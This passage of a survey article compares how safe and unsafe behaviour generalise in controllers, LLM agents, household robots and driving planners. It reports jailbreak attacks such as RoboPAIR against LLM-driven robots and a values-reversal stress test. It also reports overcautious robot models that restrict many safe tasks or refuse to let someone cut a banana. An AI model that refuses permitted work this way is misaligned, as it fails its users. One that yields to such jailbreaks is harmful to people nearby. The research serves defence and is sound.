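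Part of this gap exists only because the safe controller's gains are larger. At |*A*| = 0.1, the safe gain reaches 0.2 and the unsafe gain only 0.04, and multiplying a function by five makes it five times as steep without making it harder to learn. Dividing each controller's constant by its own largest gain reduces the safe-to-unsafe ratio from 11 to about 2.2. At |*A*| = 0.35, the same correction reduces the ratio from 3.9 to about 0.8, which makes the unsafe controller the more sensitive of the two.

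The experiments avoid this problem by dividing each squared error by the squared size of the teacher's answer. In ten-dimensional systems, a network was trained directly on the gains for 64,000 tasks. On new tasks, its error was about 12.7% with the safe teacher and 0.14% with the unsafe one, although it had fitted the safe teacher more closely in training. Numerical noise may have contributed to this gap, because the researchers' program finds the safe gains by an approximate search. A network can memorise the search's small errors on training tasks but cannot predict them on new ones.

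### The quadcopter

The quadcopter experiment uses a simulated 27-gram drone. In each task, the drone flies for two seconds towards a target position four metres up. The teachers and students are neural networks that take the drone's position, tilt, speeds and target as input and set the speeds of its four rotors. The researchers trained the unsafe teacher only to reach the target. For risk avoidance, they placed 25 forbidden cubes, each 0.8 metres wide, and trained another teacher with a heavy penalty for entering them. For risk handling, they trained a teacher against an adversary network that pushed the drone with a force of up to a fifth of its weight.

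The students learned from flights to 30 targets, and the researchers tested them on 10 others. The errors below are average squared errors relative to the teacher's command, multiplied by 10,000.

| Teacher | Error on training targets | Error on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Safe (risk avoidance) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Safe (risk handling) | 0.71 | 194.16 |

The square roots of these numbers give the typical error as a share of the size of the teacher's command. On new targets, it was about 5% for the unsafe teacher, 12% for risk avoidance and 14% for risk handling. On training targets, it was below 1% for all three.

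The student that copied the avoidance teacher did not receive the positions of the cubes. It had only the teacher's routes to 30 targets, so it could not account for a cube that blocked only the route to a new target, however simple the right controller was. Some of the error may therefore come from missing information, but that cannot explain the even larger error in risk handling, where there were no hidden obstacles.

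### The customer-records agent

The customer-records experiment tests a language model that creates and updates records in SuiteCRM, a program companies use to track customers and deals. It builds on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work in a web browser. Slutzky and colleagues replaced the benchmark's safety rules, many of which only set the order for filling in a form, with seven of their own. The agent must warn the user before it saves personal data or a deal worth more than $5,000, and before it creates a contact with neither a phone number nor an email address. It must also warn the user before entering a suspicious value, such as a phone number without ten digits or a due date earlier than the start date.

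Both teachers were GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The safe teacher had the seven rules in its prompt and the unsafe teacher did not. The student was Llama-3.2-1B, a small one-billion-parameter model from Meta. It was not given the rules and had to learn them from the teacher's actions on 24 kinds of task. The researchers tested it on six other kinds.

Here the error is the percentage of actions that do not exactly match the teacher's. On training tasks it was 16.48% with the safe teacher and 15.77% with the unsafe one. On new tasks it rose to 25.94% with the safe teacher but only to 16.93% with the unsafe one.

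### Imitation error is not a violation rate

A student can act differently from a safe teacher and still be safe, or match the teacher on nine actions out of ten and get the dangerous one wrong. So we can't tell from the quadcopter errors how often a student entered a forbidden cube or whether it reached its target.

The one-dimensional system shows that a student can imitate the safe teacher badly and still be nearly as safe. Suppose that |*A*| = 0.1 and the student uses a gain of 0.2 on every task. Because it ignores the task, its Lipschitz constant is zero, and it imitates the teacher badly wherever the penalty *q* is small. Yet with *D* = 1, its worst-case cost is never more than 0.04 above the optimum, on a scale that runs up to about 1. The theorem concerns the exactly optimal safe controller, but a slightly worse one may be just as acceptable and much easier to learn.

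The customer-records result has a similar weakness. The safe teacher writes its warnings in free text, and a warning with different wording counts as an error. The safe demonstrations contain 2,673 actions and the unsafe ones 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions come from following the rules. The gap on new tasks is 9 percentage points, so wording alone could in principle account for it, though it had little effect on training tasks, where the gap was under one point. The researchers report only imitation error, but they could settle the question by running their existing rule-checking code on the student's actions.

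The Lipschitz constant is also an imperfect proxy for generalisation. The function 1,000*q* is steep, yet a student that fits straight lines can learn it from two examples. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on other research to connect the constant to generalisation and study only imitation. A larger language model might need fewer examples, since it may already treat a nine-digit American phone number as suspicious.

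Agents trained without a teacher to copy have shown some transfer of safe behaviour to new tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes MOSAIC, a method in which a language-model agent plans, checks the plan for safety, and then either acts or refuses. The agents learned from comparisons between pairs of complete runs. On benchmarks unlike the training data, harmful behaviour fell by up to 50%, so at least half of it remained, while performance on harmless tasks held steady or improved. The experiment did not measure whether competence carries over better than safe behaviour.

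### Moving the problem into a filter

A safety filter could avoid much of the difficulty, because many hazards stay the same when the task changes. The forbidden cubes do not move when the drone gets a new target, so a control barrier function built from their coordinates would work for every target. The student could copy the unsafe teacher, which is easier to generalise from, and the filter would correct any action that led into a cube. Likewise, a few lines of code can count the digits of a phone number in any form. Consistent with this, the learned filter kept roughly the same safe starting states after the task changed, while constrained training did not.

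This works only when the safety requirement does not depend on the task. A drone that inspects a power line has to fly into a region that other drones must avoid. An engineer then has to write a filter that takes the task as an input, and specifying that filter raises the same difficulty again.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested a safety filter for diabetes treatment on new patients rather than new tasks. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they used eight constrained reinforcement-learning algorithms to train controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients. Controllers that met their safety limits on the training patients often broke them on new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin. They then added a filter that predicts a patient's blood glucose under each candidate action and steers the controller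 away from dangerous ones. For two strong algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization, time in the healthy glucose range rose by 13–14%.

The filter did not require retraining the controllers, but it needed clinical knowledge and a model of each patient. It checks predictions from a neural network, which adapts to each new patient using that patient's history. Below 60 milligrams of glucose per decilitre, the filter blocks insulin and recommends fast carbohydrates. Between 60 and 80, Kwon and colleagues switch off the predictive check because small errors made it overreact, so the patient depends on the original controller. The check resumes at 80, which leaves a margin above the clinical limit of 70. Even when the check is on, it makes a risky dose less likely but does not rule it out.

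### Robot planners that read their constraints

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, report much better results from training. They taught language models to write plans for robots in four simple domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects between rooms, and collecting spanners to tighten nuts. For each domain they wrote safety constraints by hand in PDDL3, a formal planning language. One constraint requires a particular block to be on the table before another is, and another forbids one of the robot's grippers from carrying anything. The prompt for each problem states the constraints, the available actions and the goal.

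The model first imitated plans that a conventional planner had found and a checking program had verified. It then wrote its own plans, which the checker scored for reinforcement learning. A successful plan scored +1 and an unreadable one −1. A plan that broke a safety constraint scored between −0.9 and −0.6, with a higher score the further it got before its first violation. Plans that included an impossible action or missed the goal received smaller penalties. Fan and colleagues used the same training procedure in all four domains, but they had to write the actions and constraints separately for each.

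They tested the models on 50 new problems per domain. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen3-14B, which had solved at most 2% of the problems in any domain before training.

| Domain | Solved after imitation | Solved after reinforcement | Safety violations after imitation | Safety violations after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 70% | 88% | 2% | 0% |
| Ferry | 86% | 96% | 10% | 0% |
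| Grippers | 92% | 98% | 4% | 2% |
| Spanners | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A smaller model, Llama-8B, solved 78% to 94% of problems after both stages and broke safety constraints in 0% to 4%. The models had trained on all four domains, so the test problems were new but involved familiar actions and types of constraint. Fan and colleagues call this cross-domain generalisation, but the results do not show how the models would perform in a fifth domain, such as a kitchen.

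A checker can also catch errors that remain after training. Fan and colleagues connected Qwen3-14B to SafePilot, a program that finds mistakes in a plan and prompts the model to try again. The trained model's success rate rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. The untrained model reached only 25% with SafePilot, so the checker could not replace the training.

These results are compatible with those of Slutzky and colleagues, because the planner could read each constraint, while the customer-records student had to infer its rules from examples. The planner also trained on hundreds of problems per domain, and the checker penalised its violations directly. Imitation alone left safety violations in 4% of the new problems, and reinforcement learning cut that to 0.5%, so the limits of imitation may not apply to other training methods. Fan and colleagues did not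 train a comparison model on plans without constraints, so their results don't show whether safety carried over less well than competence.

Their test of input formats comes closest to that comparison. The model had trained only on problems written in PDDL3. When the researchers rewrote the test problems in JSON, a common data format, the share of plans with impossible actions stayed at 4%, but the share with safety violations rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. Slutzky and colleagues would predict this pattern, but the increase is four plans out of 200. Rewriting the problems in ordinary English raised both shares, to 11.5% and 4% respectively.

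## Household robots and common-sense hazards

Fan and colleagues could write every constraint by hand because their robots did little more than stack blocks and carry objects between rooms. But suppose someone asks a home robot to clean the kitchen. There is bleach and an ammonia-based glass cleaner under the sink, which release toxic gas when mixed. A blanket lies on the floor, and the nearest clear surface is a space heater. The robot could mix the cleaners in a bucket and fold the blanket over the heater without hitting anything or pressing too hard on anyone.

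### From physical to semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. Control barrier functions suit this definition, but the hazard of mixing the two cleaners does not fit it. The bottles may have the same shape and weight, and only the labels show that the contents must not be mixed. Semantic safety covers common-sense constraints like this one, which depend on what objects are and what people do with them.

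Sinha and colleagues place safety constraints on a spectrum, based on how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. A robot arm swinging towards someone's face is dangerous in almost any context, and the injury follows within a second. A blanket that a robot leaves on a heater is harmless until someone turns the heater on, perhaps hours later. A filter that brakes when a collision is close would not be triggered by the blanket.

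An engineer could handle the bleach by adding a variable for what the bucket contains, but doing the same for everything else in a house is difficult. New hazards tend to need new variables, such as a guest's allergies or whether the robot loosened a jar's lid ten minutes ago, and someone has to model how each one changes. Sinha and colleagues therefore consider a full list of hazards infeasible. This is a good argument against relying on a list, but a partial list may still be worth having. Some causes of household injury are more common than others, so rules for those could prevent much of the harm.

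### Robot constitutions

The general approach is to have a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, judge whether an instruction is dangerous. Developers can guide the model with a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language placed in its prompt. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared human-written constitutions with ones that models generated from data. They also released the ASIMOV benchmark, named after the science-fiction writer whose Three Laws of Robotics were among the constitutions they tested.

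Rule generation began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator drew it in. The model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules to prevent the bad outcomes. Another program merged thousands of rules into a shorter list. In a step called auto-amending, a model invented a situation in which a rule gave the wrong answer, then reworded the rule to cover it. A separate set of questions used everyday scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals.

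The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. The last column comes from a stress test in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
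| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

For a well-behaved model, a long constitution was no better than a short one, and the "good person" rule did slightly better than a text more than 300 times its length. Detail helped when the model's values were reversed. Sermanet and colleagues suggest this is because a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" can be applied without any idea of what is good, while an appeal to good character depends entirely on having one. The model with no constitution was at a disadvantage in both columns because it was asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether the instruction violated a given text.

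The same constitution can also help one model and hurt another. On the injury questions, the Three Laws raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement from 90.6% to 92.0% but lowered Gemini's from 89.7% to 87.6%. Six generated rules raised GPT-4 Turbo's to 93.2% and Gemini's to 94.7%. These differences are small, and the validation set had only 50 scenarios, but they suggest that developers should retest a constitution whenever they change the model.

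Rules sometimes went wrong in live trials over video. The model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, and objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the banana refusal as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. They recommend that people review and edit every generated constitution, and they do not propose one for universal use.

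### Google DeepMind's later tests

The first ASIMOV benchmark mostly had models judge a described or pictured scene. In September 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, added videos of developing accidents and questions about the limits of a particular robot body, such as whether a box is too heavy for it to lift. Jindal and colleagues found that training models to reason before answering could improve how well they followed constraints, but they still found weaknesses in judging images and video and in respecting the limits of a given body. Smaller, faster models usually did worse, which matters for a robot that has to decide in time to prevent an accident.

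Google DeepMind combines this kind of judgment with separate low-level safety systems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about semantic hazards and can trigger those systems, for example to avoid collisions. The company's current robot models, released in July 2026, keep this division. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task and sends each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the benchmark covers payload and reach limits.

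*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. In one test, it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the stopping feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to deploy the robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. That restriction would seem to cover a robot working beside a hot stove. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, adds that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

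### Spotting a hazard and handling it

Two benchmarks from November 2026 show where current models fail. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 tasks based on single images and 540 based on sequences of frames, all from AI-generated videos of homes, workplaces and public places. The model had to choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or proceeding with precautions. For full credit, it also had to name the hazard and propose a workable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences.

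These scores overstate how reckless the models were. On single images, Claude chose the right response in 72.6% of cases, and in 69.6% of all cases it also named the hazard. Most of the remaining loss came from impractical or incomplete handling. Claude approved without restriction only 4.6% of the tasks that needed a refusal, a question or a precaution. It was more often too cautious. It restricted 49.2% of the tasks that were safe as they stood, and GPT-6 Astra restricted 41.7%, rates at which people would soon stop using a home robot.

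Safety training can make a model more overcautious. Cui and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on safety examples from a collection of 40,000. Its full-credit score on sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, but the share of safe sequences that it restricted also rose, from 47.4% to 71.9%. It also handed control to a human too often when it could have recovered by itself.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models controlling robot arms in closed-loop tasks, with 92 in simulation and 13 on a physical robot. In one task, the robot has to put a dumbbell into a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket while the robot is lifting the dumbbell. Six leading models had harm rates between 9% and 77%, including near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power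 strip.

Zhu and colleagues then added guard models at three points. One checks the instruction before planning starts, another checks each proposed action, and the last checks monitored operations, such as pouring or opening the gripper, just before they happen. All three receive the current camera images and use the same written policy as the planner. Users can adapt this policy to their own home or workplace. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needed ten or more checks, so the researchers switched to faster models that return only a score. The guards lowered the harm rate of all six planners and largely preserved task completion. Four of the planners caused no harm on the physical robot, but they were tested on only 13 tasks, which is too few to conclude much about safety in a kitchen.

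### RoboGuard: from general rules to a checked plan

A guard model has to get every judgment right at the moment of action. RoboGuard, presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model before the robot acts and leaves enforcement to ordinary code. It starts with a few general rules, which in the experiments were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The designer also supplies a list of commands describing what the robot can do.

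While the robot works, it builds a map of the places and objects it has found. A language model reads the map and reasons step by step about how each rule applies to it. For example, if the map contains a person, the rule against harm becomes a ban on driving into that person's location. This model never sees the user's request, so a malicious user cannot use the request to manipulate it.

The model writes its constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. RoboGuard's test robot had wheels and did no cleaning, but the notation would also suit the two cleaners:

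G(*bleach* → (¬*ammonia* W *rinse*))

Here G means "at every step" and W means "until, if ever". If the robot pours bleach into the bucket, it must not add ammonia until it has rinsed the bucket. A second formula would cover the case where the ammonia goes in first.

A conventional program turns the combined formulas into a state machine and checks the planner's proposal against it, one action at a time. Suppose the plan is to pour bleach, wipe the counter and pour ammonia. Pouring bleach moves the machine from "clean" to "bleach in bucket", wiping leaves it there, and pouring ammonia moves it to a forbidden state. RoboGuard then rejects the plan and falls back on the safety constraints alone. If the plan included a rinse before the ammonia, it would pass unchanged.

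Ravichandran and colleagues prove that everything this program outputs satisfies the formulas, regardless of what the planner proposed. They do not prove that the formulas, which a language model wrote, are the right ones. In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the verifier is sound but the specification may be wrong.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. GPT-4o was both the planner and the model that wrote the constraints. The attacks included RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for prompts to get around a robot's safety training. The table gives the share of simulated attacks that succeeded.

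| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full view of the guard and map | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner's own safety training was enough for plain requests but nearly useless against a determined attacker. RoboGuard remained effective even when the attacker could see its internal state. On a real wheeled robot, all of the RoboPAIR attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. Because the test used 35 harmful prompts, the true attack success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence.

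The failures came from missing or wrong constraints. In some scenes the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in the office-building scenes rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also completed every harmless task, but there were only ten, and they involved finding objects and inspecting safe areas. They provide little evidence about whether RoboGuard would share the excessive caution that Cui and colleagues measured.

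To move RoboGuard to another robot, a designer rewrites the command list and may add a rule. The state-machine code stays the same, and the language model writes the formulas that an expert would otherwise write for each room. The map becomes the weak point because the formulas depend on what it records. If a person poured bleach into a bucket before the robot arrived, and the map records only "bucket", no formula will cover the bleach. Temporal logic also handles speeds and forces poorly, so a hazard such as sloshing hot soup would need another enforcement method, such as a control barrier function.

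### Stored constraints and what carries over

Blocking a bad plan can still leave a kitchen unsafe. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises rule-based guards, including those written in AgentSpec, for aborting tasks when the robot should remove the hazard and carry on. For example, if there is a towel on the hob, a robot told to heat soup should move the towel first.

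*SAFEMIND* (2025) describes an agent, SafeMindAgent, that gives its planner relevant constraints before the planner commits to a plan. The agent stores 300 constraints in plain language, each naming a cause and a consequence. One is that water can cause short circuits in electronic devices. For each task, the agent retrieves the three constraints closest in meaning, and a small model discards any that don't apply. The agent searches again once it has a draft plan and a description of the scene, and finally checks the actions against the constraints.

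The accompanying benchmark distinguishes three kinds of constraint. Factual constraints must hold at every step, such as keeping a hand away from a spinning blade. Causal constraints require one action to come before another, such as releasing the pressure before opening a pressure cooker. Temporal constraints set a time window. Using GPT-4o, SafeMindAgent produced plans without a violation in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for the safest of five other agent designs, and it completed 93.8% of tasks. A GPT-4 judge assessed the written plans, and no robot carried them out.

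The researchers tested how well the constraints transfer by filling the store with 300 entries from one type of task at a time. The table shows the share of plans without a violation. The bottom row gives results from a separate experiment, which ran the same planner with no store and no safety checks.

| Source of the constraints | Dangerous instructions | Dangerous surroundings | Order of steps |
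|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 58.6% | 72.3% | 65.5% |
| Dangerous surroundings | 41.0% | 75.7% | 65.4% |
| Order of steps | 32.4% | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| Equal mix | 56.2% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| None | 18.6% | 37.2% | 54.5% |

Each single-source store beat the other two on its own type of task and did worse on the others, but even a poorly matched store was better than none. Constraints about order transferred worst to other types of task, scoring 32.4% on dangerous instructions, compared with 58.6% for constraints drawn from such instructions.

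The explanation in *SAFEMIND* is that instructions and surroundings both mostly involve factual constraints, which overlap heavily in meaning, while rules about order depend more on the particular task. A factual rule can help even when it doesn't address the specific danger. In one example, an agent had to put a heavy vase on a table where a cat was lying. It overlooked the danger to the cat but avoided the harm because it retrieved a general rule about placing heavy objects stably. A rule to release pressure before opening a lid doesn't help in this way outside pressure cookers. However, the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because constraints from dangerous surroundings also did poorly on dangerous instructions, at 41.0%.

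The mixed store had only about 100 constraints on order, but it led to better results on order tasks than the store with 300. A planner may need facts to work out a safe order. For example, knowing that an empty pot can overheat is a reason to fill it before lighting the stove. When an instruction stated the required order explicitly, SafeMindAgent followed it in 98.0% of cases, so the main difficulty is knowing the right order.

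Time limits were harder to follow even when the instruction stated them, and 84.0% of plans respected them. The researchers wrote these limits into each task instead of the store because, for example, how long rice can safely stay on the heat depends on the rice and the stove. The final check then enforced the limits.

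## Hand-written and learned driving planners in simulation

Roads are largely standardised. Detailed maps show the centreline of every lane, most drivers stay between the markings, and everyone is supposed to follow the same traffic rules. Engineers can therefore write much of a car's driving behaviour by hand, and researchers have compared these hand-written planners with neural networks that learned to drive from data.

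A driving planner takes in the route, a map, and the positions and speeds of nearby objects, and returns a trajectory, which gives the car's intended position at each moment over the next few seconds. Another program turns the trajectory into steering and braking. Hand-written and learned planners are both specific to driving, but engineers write the rules for the first kind, while the second kind learns from data. To handle an unfamiliar road layout, an engineer can add a rule to a hand-written planner, while a learned one may need more training on new data.

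### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a planner's trajectory with the one a human driver took in a recording. The planner's output does not affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves a simulated car, so a small steering error changes the planner's next input. Such errors can build up until the car leaves the road.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test starts from a recorded situation and lasts 15 seconds. In closed-loop tests, the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car by following a simple driving rule.

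The closed-loop score is a weighted average of four qualities, multiplied by penalty factors for serious faults such as causing a collision or leaving the road. Causing a crash with another vehicle reduces the score to zero. The weights are 5 for keeping clear of imminent collisions, 5 for making progress, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A car that covers only 60% of the expected distance but is otherwise perfect scores (5 + 5 × 0.6 + 4 + 2)/16, or 87.5 out of 100.

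Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. A small network that received only the centreline and the car's own recent motion scored 86 in open loop, more than any other planner they tested, but only 54 in closed loop with reactive traffic. A simple hand-written planner scored 38 in open loop and 77 in the same closed-loop test.

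### From a car-following equation to PDM-Closed

The simple planner was the Intelligent Driver Model, an equation from 2000 for simulating traffic. The car follows the centreline of its lane and accelerates at

d*v*/d*t* = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*m*/*s*)²].

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the distance to the vehicle ahead, *m* a safety margin and *a* the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how acceleration decreases near the target speed. With *a* = 1 m/s², *v*₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and *m* = 15 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 0.55 m/s² if the vehicle ahead is 30 m away. It brakes at 0.2 m/s² if the gap is 15 m, and at 1.45 m/s² if the gap is 10 m. On an empty road the last term is zero and the car speeds up to *v*₀.

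Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed worked everywhere. Some made the car aggressive and others made it too slow. Their planner, PDM-Closed, tries several in each planning cycle:

1. It takes the centreline of the lanes that lead to the destination.
2. It predicts that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
3. It uses the Intelligent Driver Model to propose 15 trajectories. These combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centreline, a metre to the left and a metre to the right.
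4. It simulates how the car would follow each proposal for four seconds.
5. It scores the results for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

The full planner scored 92 with reactive traffic. Its score fell to 86 without the forecast, 88 without the choice of speeds and 89 without the sideways shifts.

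### The 2023 result and the objections to it

On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. The best learned planner in the comparison, PlanCNN, scored 72 and 73. A version of PDM-Closed with an added neural network won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The network raised the open-loop score but did not improve the driving, because it was meant to correct only the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car did not use.

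Learned planners have since caught up on this test. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 93.8 with reactive traffic for GIGAFLOW, a closed-source planner that learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation.

There were also good reasons to doubt that the 2023 result would hold elsewhere. nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which PDM-Closed is also based on. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may give such planners an unfair advantage. However, PDM-Closed did just as well when the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving.

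Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the function PDM-Closed uses to choose among its proposed trajectories closely resembles nuPlan's own metric. This similarity may explain part of the planner's lead, but the plain Intelligent Driver Model has no such function and still beat PlanCNN by 77 to 72.

PDM-Closed also received a detailed map and the exact position of every object, which a real car does not have. It cannot change lanes, so its near-perfect score suggests that Val14 contains few situations that require a lane change.

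Learned planners also had trouble transferring to new cities. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained one only on data from Las Vegas. With reactive traffic, it scored 57 out of 100 in Las Vegas, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. A planner that follows mapped centrelines would get the correct side of the road from the map.

### More realistic traffic

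*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-following vehicles with ones controlled by a neural network trained to imitate real traffic. These vehicles sometimes yield at junctions or edge around an obstacle, which the Intelligent Driver Model cannot do. The table shows closed-loop scores on random and hard sets of scenarios.

| Planner | Random, rule-based traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, rule-based traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
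|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

Switching from rule-based to learned traffic reversed the ranking on hard scenarios but not on random ones, so the first objection was partly right. However, the comparison is biased toward learned planners. The hard scenarios were chosen because PDM-Closed did badly on them, and learned traffic may suit learned planners just as rule-based traffic suits rule-based ones. Still, the learned traffic seems more realistic. On the random set, replaying the human driver's own trajectory scored 94.3 among learned vehicles and only 75.9 among rule-based ones.

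Learned planners can depend on familiar traffic too. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in eight kinds of traffic, including aggressive and cautious drivers. In highly interactive scenarios, a planner trained by reinforcement learning among copies of itself scored 59 among vehicles controlled by the same kind of network, 45 among vehicles using the Intelligent Driver Model and 37 among replayed human drivers. PDM-Closed scored 29, 24 and 21 in the same three kinds of traffic. On randomly chosen scenarios with Intelligent Driver Model traffic, PDM-Closed scored higher than the learned planner, 64 to 58.

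### Blocked lanes, accidents and work zones

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) describes *interPlan*, a benchmark of situations that a planner cannot solve by lane-following. Its 80 scenarios were made by adding obstacles, vehicles, pedestrians or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. Examples include a crash blocking the lane and a pedestrian stepping out at a bus stop.

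PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42. It scored zero at accident sites, where it stopped behind the crashed cars. In 30 scenarios that required a lane change, it had no collisions but never reached the correct lane. With jaywalkers it scored 48, compared with 66 for the plain Intelligent Driver Model. PDM-Closed looks two seconds ahead, and in two of the jaywalker scenarios a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that window.

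The five learned planners scored between 4 and 25, so training on ordinary driving had not prepared them for these situations either. Hallgarten and colleagues got the best result by having a language model choose a manoeuvre, such as merging left or overtaking, from a short list once a second, and having PDM-Closed work out the motion. This scored 53 with the small model Llama-7B, while language models that wrote the trajectory themselves scored 16 to 22.

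An engineer can also write the missing rules. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended PDM-Closed in *RAD-LAD* into a planner called RAD, which looks for new paths at every step and considers neighbouring lanes. RAD also uses manoeuvres drawn from recorded human driving, so it is not purely hand-written. When the way is blocked, it reduces the penalties for leaving the permitted driving area or driving against the traffic. The team also trained LAD, a planner based on a small language model, and combined it with RAD.

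| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 42 |
| RAD | Mostly hand-written | 92 | 72 |
| LAD | Learned | 78 | 40 |
| RAD-LAD | Combined | 92 | 74 |
| Mosaic | Combined | 94 | 54 |

RAD gained 30 points on interPlan without losing any on ordinary driving, and adding LAD gained only two more. On the hard nuPlan scenarios, RAD scored 80.5 and RAD-LAD 81.4, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many of the hard cases were hard only because PDM-Closed couldn't change lanes.

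This is good evidence that experts can repair a hand-written planner, but weaker evidence of transfer. RAD's designers knew how PDM-Closed had failed, and they tested some of their changes on interPlan scenarios outside the benchmark set. They also had to weaken two safety penalties so that the planner could get past obstacles. Someone has to decide when driving into the oncoming lane is acceptable, and the answer may differ between a quiet street and a fast road.

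*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed work zones from dashcam videos in 17 American cities and ran existing planners in them without modification. With replayed traffic, the hand-written planner PDM-Closed scored 53.0, and three learned planners scored 17.7 to 32.7. Pluto, a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism, scored highest, at 57.5. The hand-written rules carried over to work zones better than the learned driving did, but all the scores were poor. Cones often guide traffic away from the mapped centreline, so planners that follow it can go wrong.

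### Rules that plan and rules that check

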